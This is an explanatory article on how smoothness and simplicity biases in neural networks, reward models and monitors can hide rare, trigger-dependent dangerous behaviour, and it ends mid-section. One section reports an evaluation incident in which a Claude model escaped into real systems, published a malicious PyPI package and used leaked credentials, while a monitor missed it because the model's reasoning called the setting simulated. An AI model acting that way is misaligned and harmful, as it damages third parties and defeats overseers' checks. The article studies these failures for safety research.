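# How smoothness and simplicity assumptions in AI models, reward models and monitors hide rare, dangerous behaviour

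## How can a design assumption hide a rare behaviour?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one function over another when both fit the training data. Neural networks mostly favour simple, smooth functions. A smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. This bias is usually what makes the networks useful, but it can also create a blind spot, as can a similar assumption in the systems that train and check them. A blind spot is a class of cases that a system systematically misses because of how people built, trained or tested it. Dangerous behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million, or only when a particular phrase is present, could easily fall into one.

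A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns one list of numbers, which may represent the pixels of an image or the words of a question, into another. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. It produces a reply by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies.

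Training sets a model's parameters. Developers choose a loss, a formula that measures the gap between the actual and the desired output as a single number, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss on the training examples. The desired output is easy to get when the task is to predict the next word of a sentence. But no formula exists for "a helpful and harmless answer", so developers train a second network, a reward model, on judgements by people or other AI systems about which answers are better. The reward model scores any answer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Once the model is in use, a monitor checks its inputs, outputs or internal states and flags dangerous ones. People can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so most of what the monitor doesn't flag goes unread.

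### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has observed the outputs for m of those inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves by counting that exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions match the observations, because each unobserved input can have any of the k outputs independently of the others. For any one unobserved input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output.

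The worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the value at 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0. But the cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the three observations just as well and gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and a learner that began with equal belief in all of them would still consider every answer at 0 equally likely. Preferring a small family of functions doesn't solve the problem, because there are 361 straight lines and it is easy to write down a family of 361 cubics that includes the one above. Experience with earlier problems doesn't solve it either, because the same count applies to a sequence of whole problems. The learner needs something other than the data to choose between the answers.

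Some functions return their input in every case but one. Sixteen inputs are unobserved and each has 18 possible wrong values, so 288 such functions fit the three observations. A learner that settles on "return the input" rejects all of them. If one of the 288 is the true function, the learner will be right on 18 of the 19 inputs, and its training data could not have revealed the error on the remaining input.

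A bias towards simplicity may or may not miss such an exception, depending on how simplicity is measured. The rule "return x, unless x is 0" is short as a line of code, but as a polynomial in this 19-number world it has degree 18, the highest that any function there needs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that description length depends on the language used. They add that favouring low degree is a sensible rule of thumb for some functions but works very badly for a simple staircase function that jumps at every multiple of ten.

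A bias towards simplicity usually works well in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world problems disproportionately generate data with short descriptions and that neural networks share this preference. They found that networks designed for images could compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields. This is good evidence that the bias suits most data, but much weaker evidence that it suits rare exceptions, because data can be simple nearly everywhere and still contain a few.

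### Rare and discontinuous behaviour

A behaviour is rare if few inputs produce it, and discontinuous if a small change to the input switches it on. People discussing AI risk often treat rarity and discontinuity as the same thing, perhaps because the most alarming cases have both properties, but either can occur without the other.

A translation program that makes more mistakes as sentences get longer shows a common, gradual behaviour. A program that reports whether a whole number is even shows a common but discontinuous one, because half of all whole numbers are even and adding one always flips the answer. A car's camera system that loses accuracy steadily as fog thickens shows a rare, gradual behaviour on a road that has very thick fog for only a few hours a year. A model that writes sound code until the prompt contains one particular string of characters, and then plants a security hole,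 shows a rare, discontinuous behaviour. Such a string is a trigger, a specific input condition under which a model's behaviour changes abruptly.

The distinction matters because different assumptions fail in each case. A smoothness prior, the assumption that similar inputs should receive similar outputs, gets the even numbers wrong even though half the training data contradict it. The fog poses no such difficulty. A tester who never met thick fog could still plot the errors in light and moderate fog and extend the line, with some risk. Nobody can extend a line to the trigger string, since a prompt with one character out of place may look perfectly healthy. (Text has no continuity in the strict mathematical sense. "Small" here means a change at one position or a few.)

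A language model's behaviour can also be rare because the model samples its replies at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. This probability can be tiny without being zero. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for seven behaviours, such as a profane word or a stray Chinese character. Where they found enough instances to measure, the probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. The same prompt can produce different replies, so someone who tried it once and got a clean one would learn very little about the rarest of these behaviours.

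### The arithmetic of scale

If each failure counts as one error, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query adds at most a millionth to the average error rate. A model that would otherwise answer 90% of questions correctly still answers at least 89.9999% correctly. On a test of 10,000 questions, random variation in which questions are chosen typically moves the score by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly 3,000 times the largest drop the failure could cause on average.

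A failure that occurs on average once in a million queries will happen about 1,000 times a day in a system that handles a billion queries a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT alone handled over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would mean over 2,500 such failures daily. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out. If each query independently has probability p of producing the failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, a test of a million has about a 63% chance, and a test of a billion is almost certain to reveal it.

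This calculation assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use. Even then, a test can miss a failure because it is too small, though there are statistical methods for forecasting what it missed. Jones and colleagues distinguish this problem from the more familiar worry that users will ask different things from testers.

A thousand failures a day give the same average error rate whether they are stray Chinese characters, which are a nuisance, or working instructions for a poison, which could kill people. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of danger.

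### Where the assumptions enter

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces inductive bias to the design of the network, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data. For example, training an image recogniser on rotated copies of each picture builds in the assumption that rotation makes no difference. This assumption works for recognising cats but not for telling a 6 from a 9. To explain hidden behaviour, we must also consider assumptions that greatly affect what people find out about a network without changing what it does.

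- The network itself. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists properties that come with particular designs. Convolution, which applies one small filter at every position of an image, carries the assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. Other tendencies emerge in training, among them spectral bias, the tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first.
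- The loss. Averaging over examples gives a catastrophic case the same weight as a trivial one unless somebody decides otherwise.
- The reward model. It has to score answers unlike any that the judges compared, and it does so by generalising from the ones they did compare. It can also inherit whatever the judges failed to notice.
- The pooling step, which combines a monitor's scores for many tokens into one score. A mean over thousands of harmless tokens can swamp a dangerous sentence.
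- The anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the usual ones. It rests on the assumption that dangerous things look unusual.
- The test set. Its makers assume that the situations they thought to include stand in for the ones they did not.

Any of these assumptions can exclude a case silently, meaning that the usual metrics do not change. Suppose the system were replaced with one that handles the case correctly and is otherwise identical. The exclusion is silent if the training loss, benchmark scores and number of monitor alerts all stay the same at the precision people read them. Developers can investigate a fault that lowers a test score by five points, but they have no reason to look for a silent one, and they tend to learn of it from an accident or from a search begun for other reasons.

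### A case noticed late

Something similar happened in 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills with exercises in which the model attacks a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, had ended in break-ins at three real organisations. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it,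 and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity.

The review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August and published an alignment assessment in September that added a fourth incident, a single run from January. A wider scan then covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged, and the scan found nothing else as severe. The tiny rate of seven runs in 481 million isn't very meaningful, because the pool included training logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

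The harmful behaviour arose in a rare situation, a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether its surroundings were real and no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic had never tested that combination, and its pre-release audits gave no warning. The harmful response was not rare in that situation. When Anthropic rebuilt it in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, though the true figure is probably lower because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke such behaviour. The demonstrable blind spots were in the choice of tests and the search through the transcripts. The assessment does not trace the misconduct to a smoothness or simplicity bias in the network.

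The model's actions also changed abruptly as the evidence became more explicit. The researchers replayed the PyPI run from points before the upload and added clues, such as certificate details, that the network was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to write that the target might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. The researchers then inserted one line stating that the host was live on the public internet. Uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of the replays the model looked for a simulated way to make the upload. A tester who had tried only the subtler clues might have concluded that evidence made no difference to the model's actions.

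Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the PyPI run. One that reviews completed transcripts flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The classifiers that block hacking requests in a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped this run and the other incidents in the July report, but Anthropic turns them off during hacking tests because they flag so much of the test itself.

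## Why do networks learn smooth functions first?

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn a function's broad shape before its fine detail. It probably has the best-developed theory of any smoothness bias. For simplified networks, researchers can calculate roughly how much longer a sharp feature takes to learn than a gentle one, and how much a shortage of examples adds to the delay.

### What frequency means for a function

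The frequency of a sine wave is the number of full cycles it completes over a given interval. Almost any function on that interval equals a sum of sine waves with different frequencies, heights (amplitudes) and starting points. A function that changes gradually needs mostly low frequencies, but one that changes abruptly also needs high ones, because a low-frequency wave can rise steeply only if it is very tall.

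A function that equals −1 on the first half of the interval and 1 on the second half is a sum of sine waves with odd frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, where the wave of frequency k has amplitude 4/(πk). The amplitudes shrink slowly, so the wave of frequency 101 is still about 1% as tall as the first. Leaving out everything above frequency 10 turns the jump into a ramp about a tenth of the interval wide, with ripples on both sides.

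A narrow spike is harder to build from low frequencies. Suppose a function equals 1 on a stretch one hundredth of the interval wide and 0 everywhere else. The wave of frequency k now has amplitude 2 sin(πk/100)/(πk), which stays close to 0.02 for all the low frequencies and first reaches zero at frequency 100. Each wave contributes so little that the spike only appears when dozens of them are added together. Without the frequencies above 10, the spike becomes a bump about 0.21 high and several times too wide. If the function were a danger score with an alarm threshold of 0.5, this approximation would never set off the alarm.

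For an image classifier, the relevant frequency is that of the mapping from pixels to answers, not that of the picture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call this response frequency in *Frequency Principle*. A photograph of a picket fence is full of closely spaced stripes, but a classifier that answers "fence" for it and for every slightly altered copy is a smooth function near that photograph. If slightly changing a few pixels flips the answer, the function has high frequencies there.

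### The first experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the wave of frequency 50 was ten times as tall as the wave of frequency 5 and so accounted for 100 times as much of the initial squared error.

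In another experiment, nudging a trained network's parameters in random directions degraded the high-frequency parts of its output much sooner than the low-frequency parts. This suggests that sharp features depend on many parameters being finely tuned to one another.

To test more realistic data than sine waves on a line, Rahaman and colleagues also used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added a wave to the target outputs as noise. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's performance on clean examples. With high-frequency noise, the network learned the true targets before the noise, so its error on clean examples fell early in training and then rose.

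Xu and colleagues found the same order on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, without adding noise. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and a full frequency analysis in that many dimensions is impractical, so the team analysed frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. They also split the target function into a smoothed version and a remainder and tracked the error in each. The error in the smoothed part fell much faster in every network they report, including VGG16, an image-recognition network.

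Gradual correction doesn't always remove low-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues solved a physics equation both with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a conventional technique that improves a guess step by step. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first.

### Why each part of the error shrinks at its own speed

Suppose a network gives outputs f₁, …, fₙ on n training examples whose targets are y₁, …, yₙ. Write e for the list of errors f − y, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves the parameters θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

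Δθ = −η Jᵀe

Here η is the step size, and J is a table that records how quickly each output changes as each parameter changes. Moving the parameters by Δθ changes the outputs by about JΔθ, so the errors change by

Δe = −η JJᵀe = −η Ke

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j measures how much a correction for example j also changes the output on example i.

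Some patterns of error are eigenvectors of K, which means that multiplying one by K only rescales it by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Each training step multiplies that part of the error by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the fraction left is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, or approximately exp(−ηλt). Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and as long as K stays the same, each pattern shrinks independently. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of this kind, and *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that training splits up in this way.

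λ is small for high frequencies because similar inputs activate many of the same units, so correcting the output for one example also changes the output for its neighbours. These corrections add up when the errors vary slowly, since neighbouring examples then need corrections in the same direction, but they mostly cancel when the errors alternate between positive and negative over short distances.

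*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a very wide two-layer network with training examples spread evenly around a circle. The error patterns are then sine waves, and a wave of frequency k has an eigenvalue λ close to 1/(π²k²), except at the very lowest frequencies. With learning rate η, an error shrinks to 5% of its original size when exp(−ηλt) = 0.05, so the training time t is about 3/(ηλ). Training time therefore grows as k², and doubling the frequency quadruples it.

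Basri and colleagues then trained real networks on one frequency at a time until 5% of the error remained. The training time grew with the frequency k, as k to the power 1.94 for both the two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and shortcut connections between them. These results agree closely with the theory, even though it covers only the two-layer network.

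In a separate demonstration, a network learned a sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole function after about 22,000, or 440 times as long. The k² rule gives a ratio of about 12. A complete fit is a stricter standard than a 5% error, which may explain part of the gap. The rule is a better guide to how training time grows with frequency than to how long a particular run will take.

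The same analysis also includes a proof that a two-layer network can't represent any odd frequency above 1 if its units lack the constant they normally add to their weighted sums. Earlier theoretical work had left out this constant because it seemed to make no difference. When Basri and colleagues fitted a network without the constants to 51 points from a wave of frequency 3, adjusting only its second layer, it passed through every point but was badly wrong in between, so its training error didn't reveal the failure.

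### How sparse data adds to the delay

So far the examples have been evenly spread, which real training data never is. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, repeated the analysis for a circle divided into regions, each with its own density of examples. Within a region of density p, they showed that an error pattern f with eigenvalue λ satisfies

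f″ = −(p/(πλ)) f

A wave of frequency κ satisfies f″ = −κ²f. Matching the two equations gives λ = p/(πκ²), so the training time is proportional to κ²/p. Halving the number of examples in a region doubles the time the network needs to learn a given wave there. Intuitively, each example adds to the parameter updates, and a sparse region has fewer examples.

The matching argument is only a sketch. The paper's theorem bounds the time to learn a wave around the whole circle by κ²/p\*, up to logarithmic factors, where p\* is the lowest density anywhere. In an experiment with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the measured learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89.

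The evidence is weaker beyond the circle. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues conjecture that the time grows as κ³/p. They found roughly cubic growth with frequency, but regions with two, three and four times the density learned only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They suspect that their sampling of the sphere was to blame. In general they expect the exponent to equal the number of coordinates needed to describe a point, which is two for the circle and three for the sphere. (The 2019 paper gives a general exponent one lower than this, which doesn't match its own results for the circle and the sphere.)

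The two delays multiply. The table shows the training time on the circle, relative to the time for a wave of frequency 1 in a region of usual density.

| Frequency of the feature | Usual density | One tenth of it | One thousandth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

The bottom right entry is for a feature of frequency 20 in a region with a thousandth of the usual data, which takes 20² × 1,000 = 400,000 times as long to learn as the easiest feature. If the easiest feature takes 100 training steps, this one takes 40 million. If the developers train for 100,000 steps, a thousand times as long as the easiest feature needs, the hard feature will still have exp(−3 × 1,000/400,000), or about 99%, of its original error.

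They would be unlikely to notice. If the sparse region covers a tenth of the circle, only about one training example in 9,000 comes from it, so the remaining error has almost no effect on the average loss.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The network learns frequency 1 faster than it would under the 1/k² pattern, so with the exact eigenvalues for evenly spread data, the frequency factor is about 890 instead of 400.

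No amount of training can make up for too few samples. A tenth of the circle contains two full cycles of a wave of frequency 20. With 9,000 training examples, about one would fall in that region, which is too few to recover two cycles. A fast function with too few samples can even look like a slow one, which engineers call aliasing. Xu and colleagues showed something similar with the parity function, which depends on whether the number of −1s in a list is even or odd. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible lists of length ten. The sample contained spurious low frequencies that the full function lacks, and the network generalised badly.

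Developers often stop training early so that the network learns the real pattern but not the noise. Basri and colleagues point out that this works poorly when the density of the training data varies. By the time the network has learned a real, slowly varying pattern in a sparse region, it has already fitted rapidly varying noise in the dense ones. If developers stop early enough to avoid that noise, the network won't have learned the pattern in the sparse region, where rare cases are.

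### What the theory does not show

Networks can also learn sharp features. The theory is mainly about how fast they learn, and exp(−ηλt) eventually approaches zero for any positive λ. Basri and colleagues trained a network on MNIST after randomly changing half of the labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose steeply, then fell as it memorised the wrong labels, which were isolated exceptions with no pattern behind them.

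Learning speed still affects the trained network, because training eventually stops. The bias toward smooth functions also determines what a network does where it has no training examples. When Basri and colleagues left a gap in the training data, a deep network filled it with a slow wave instead of the more direct curve a person might draw.

The derivation also assumes that K stays constant, which is strictly true only for infinitely wide networks. In real networks, K changes as they learn useful features, and Jiang and colleagues say it is largely an open question how errors shrink in that case. The proofs for finite networks require unrealistic widths. In one theorem of Basri and colleagues (2020), the required width grows with the 24th power of the number of training examples, so ten examples would need roughly 10²⁴ units per layer.

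Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias persists for more general uneven data. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the theory to inputs outside the training set and to several deep architectures, though it still assumes a nearly constant kernel. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the bias in modern image classifiers. None of these experiments involved a large language model, so applying the k² rule to one would be a guess.

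Xu and colleagues trace the bias toward smooth functions to the smoothness of common activation functions. They prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped activation, low-frequency errors dominate the parameter updates for nearly all sufficiently small weights.

The choice of loss can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network from the same starting point with different losses, on a target with frequencies 1, 6 and 36. With ordinary squared error, the network learned 1 and 6 before 36. With a loss based on the second derivative of the output, which is common in physics problems, it learned 36 first, and the error at frequency 1 stayed large throughout the 3,000 epochs shown. Taking two derivatives of a wave multiplies its amplitude by the square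 of its frequency, and the loss then squares the result, so an error at frequency 36 counts about 1.7 million times as much as an equal error at frequency 1.

Perhaps the most important qualification is that the preference for smooth functions depends on how the input is encoded. Rahaman and colleagues placed the same one-dimensional function on curves of different shapes in a plane, from a circle to a flower with 20 petals. The networks learned high frequencies more easily as the number of petals grew. A network's input is a position in the plane, and a point travelling around a flower moves in and out rapidly, so a function that changes quickly along the curve can change fairly slowly across the plane.

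Whether a feature is sharp or smooth therefore depends on the representation. A trigger phrase that differs from harmless text by a single character may still differ greatly from it in the representation a language model computes. If so, we can infer little from the delay calculated for the circle about how quickly the model would learn the trigger.

The flower experiment also shows that good results on familiar data can reveal little about how a network behaves on other data. Rahaman and colleagues trained two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both classified points on the 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but they gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane.

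### Repairs and their side effects

If the encoding determines which functions count as sharp, changing it can make those functions easier to learn. Fourier features are inputs such as sin(20x) and cos(20x), used alongside or instead of the raw input x. A wave of frequency 20 in x is a weighted sum of these two inputs, so the network can learn it about as easily as a straight line. A related design, SIREN, uses sine as the network's activation function.

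Both repairs require choosing which frequencies to include. Feng and colleagues, who first posted their design in December 2025, start with a bank of random frequencies and, in most of their experiments, add copies at two, four and eight times those frequencies. Cross-attention then weights the waves at these frequencies differently for each input, so the network can use fast waves near a jump and slow ones elsewhere. Compared with a network that had the same bank but no cross-attention, its error was 6.4 times lower on a checkerboard function and 2.3 times lower on a function with two wave patterns that meet at a curved border. They measured these errors on the training points, so the results show a closer fit to those points but not whether predictions between them improved.

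Feng and colleagues also describe a way to find missing frequencies automatically. After a first round of training, they analyse the network's output, select the strongest frequencies and add them to the bank. On a function made of three waves, this cut the error by a factor of about 18. But the method can miss rare features, because in that test it kept only frequencies with more than 2% of the largest amplitude. Suppose the spike described earlier, one hundredth of the interval wide, sat on top of a wave of amplitude 1. Each of the spike's component waves would have an amplitude just under 0.02, so the selection step would discard them even if the first round had captured the spike perfectly. A lower threshold would help, but would also let in more noise.

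Another option is to change the training algorithm instead of the network. Jiang and colleagues study methods that rescale each step so that an error pattern shrinks at a rate of λ/(μ + λ) instead of λ, where μ is a small constant. For two patterns whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of 400, setting μ to the smaller eigenvalue would make the rates differ by a factor of only about two. Each step takes more computation, and in tests on MNIST the final accuracy on new images was lower than with standard methods. Switching back to a standard method late in training recovered the lost accuracy.

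*CFNN* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows the side effects most clearly. It compares several designs on the function x₁x₂/x₃, which has a sharp peak in some places and is nearly flat in others. A plain network had a relative error of 0.0213 at low frequencies and 0.0389 at high ones, and it flattened the peak. SIREN reduced the high-frequency error to 0.0229 but had the worst low-frequency error of all the designs, 0.0316. In the flat regions, SIREN and another high-frequency design added ripples that the true function lacks. Networks with Fourier features fell between these extremes. A monitor that flattens peaks could miss a danger, and one that adds ripples could raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

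Wang and colleagues' own design, which builds its output from ratios of polynomials, had the lowest error in both bands, 0.0094 and 0.0106. It isn't clear how far this result would carry over to other problems, since the test function is itself a ratio of polynomials and so suits the design unusually well. The winning version also assumes smoothness, because its denominators never fall below 1. This keeps training stable but rules out sudden jumps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a different version for discontinuous functions.

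## Why do networks settle on simple rules, and which rules do they miss?

Spectral bias concerns how rapidly a function varies, but a function can also be simple in other ways, such as depending on a single feature of the input or having a short description. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or features when more complex ones fit as well or better. The resulting errors are sometimes obvious, but they may not show up in the usual test scores.

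### A simple feature can crowd out better ones

Suppose a network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for every bear except polar bears. Shape would work for those too, but it requires a more complex rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate artificial datasets in which the researchers controlled how complex each feature was and how well it predicted the answer.

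In one dataset, each example has 50 features, and any one of them is enough to identify its class. The first feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier using one of those features needs four cut-offs.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to break any connection with the class. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all the complex features at once, its answers and the scores behind them stayed the same. The result held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Once the simple feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so they could learn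 the complex features.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. Each image in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. If someone put a zero above a truck, these networks would classify it with the car images, with the same confidence. Shah and colleagues point out that this could defeat methods that detect unusual inputs from a network's output scores, since the scores don't change when the ignored features do.

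Networks can also prefer a simple feature to more accurate complex ones. In another experiment, the simple feature carried no information for 10% of the examples, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The complex features still predicted perfectly. Small networks scored 94–95% on new examples and used only the simple feature, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. A developer who saw that score would have no obvious reason to think that 100% was possible. On these datasets, combining several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

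Features in natural data are rarely so easy to separate. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Those demonstrations are strong evidence that a network can completely ignore a better feature, but they don't measure how often this happens with natural data.

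### A built-in Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue that networks are biased towards simplicity before any training, because randomly chosen parameters are much more likely to give simple functions than complex ones.

They studied functions that take seven bits (0s and 1s) and return one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function amounts to a list of 128 outputs, giving 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They estimated a function's complexity, K, from how much a standard compression method could shorten its list. They then drew random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit of complexity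 roughly halved it.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so if every function were equally likely, almost every function drawn would be complex. But the probability that a network produces a particular function falls as 2⁻ᴷ. This cancels the growth, so the network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this preference explains why networks generalise by weakening it, which they did by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The network with the weaker preference made many more errors on the test inputs when the true function was simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. Even the weaker preference made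 the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but that was too little to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs gave a similar pattern, though the team couldn't calculate all the theory's quantities for them.

In the network with the stronger preference for simplicity, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the true one. Mingard and colleagues also warn that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find, although they couldn't strengthen it enough to test this.

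Specifying one arbitrary input among 128 takes about seven bits. If a function's probability were exactly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its description length in bits, adding an exception at one of those inputs would make the function about 128 times less likely. With 20-bit inputs, an exception would make it about a million times less likely. But if the training data includes the exception and the network must fit every example, the function without the exception is ruled out.

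In practice, training often stops before a network fits every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model the trade-off by treating learning as data compression. In their account, a network settles on the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions. When data are scarce, L(p) dominates, so a crude rule has the lower total. A more complex rule takes over when it saves more bits across all N examples than its longer description adds. Marty and colleagues estimate that added length from the excess loss that a network accumulates while it learns the rule.

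The first experiment tested the account with coloured handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than five, and the colour was an imperfect clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In a second experiment, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the answer better than the shape did, but only in the settings that produced the training data. More data made these networks less reliable, because they switched from using the shape to using memorised watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

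This account may explain the result with the 95% feature. The simple rule is no better than a coin flip on 10% of the examples. Each of those labels takes one bit to specify, so the rule needs about 0.1 extra bits per example. If a network needs n examples to learn a complex feature on its own, describing that feature could take up to about n bits. The network might then need about 10n examples to switch to the complex feature, so a training set large enough to teach that feature by itself could still be too small to make the network use it. Shah and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

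### Sensitivity, or smoothness for strings

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel and repeatedly combine information from different positions. Researchers often study their biases by training small transformers on strings of bits, where simplicity can be defined exactly.

A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-position changes that would flip the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, describe sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The table gives the values for five functions of 20 bits, each with 1,048,576 possible inputs.

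| Function | Outputs 1 when | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | the number of 1s is even | 20 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | more than half the bits are 1 | about 3.5 | 695,860 |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | every bit is 1 | about 0.00004 | 1,048,555 |
| Constant | never | 0 | 1,048,576 |

A function chosen at random would have an average sensitivity of about 10.

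A preference for low sensitivity is a version of spectral bias for strings. Any function of 20 bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over a different subset of the positions, much as a function on an interval is a sum of sine waves. Parities over many positions correspond to high-frequency waves, and functions with high average sensitivity put more weight on them.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one token at a time. Transformers had much lower sensitivity than LSTMs when parameters were drawn at random from a wide range. Both had low sensitivity with the starting values that developers normally use, though transformers still had less. The researchers then trained both designs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no training errors. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended far lower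 in the transformers, so the two designs treated strings outside the training set differently.

### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this preference by studying how a transformer's output depends on its parameters.

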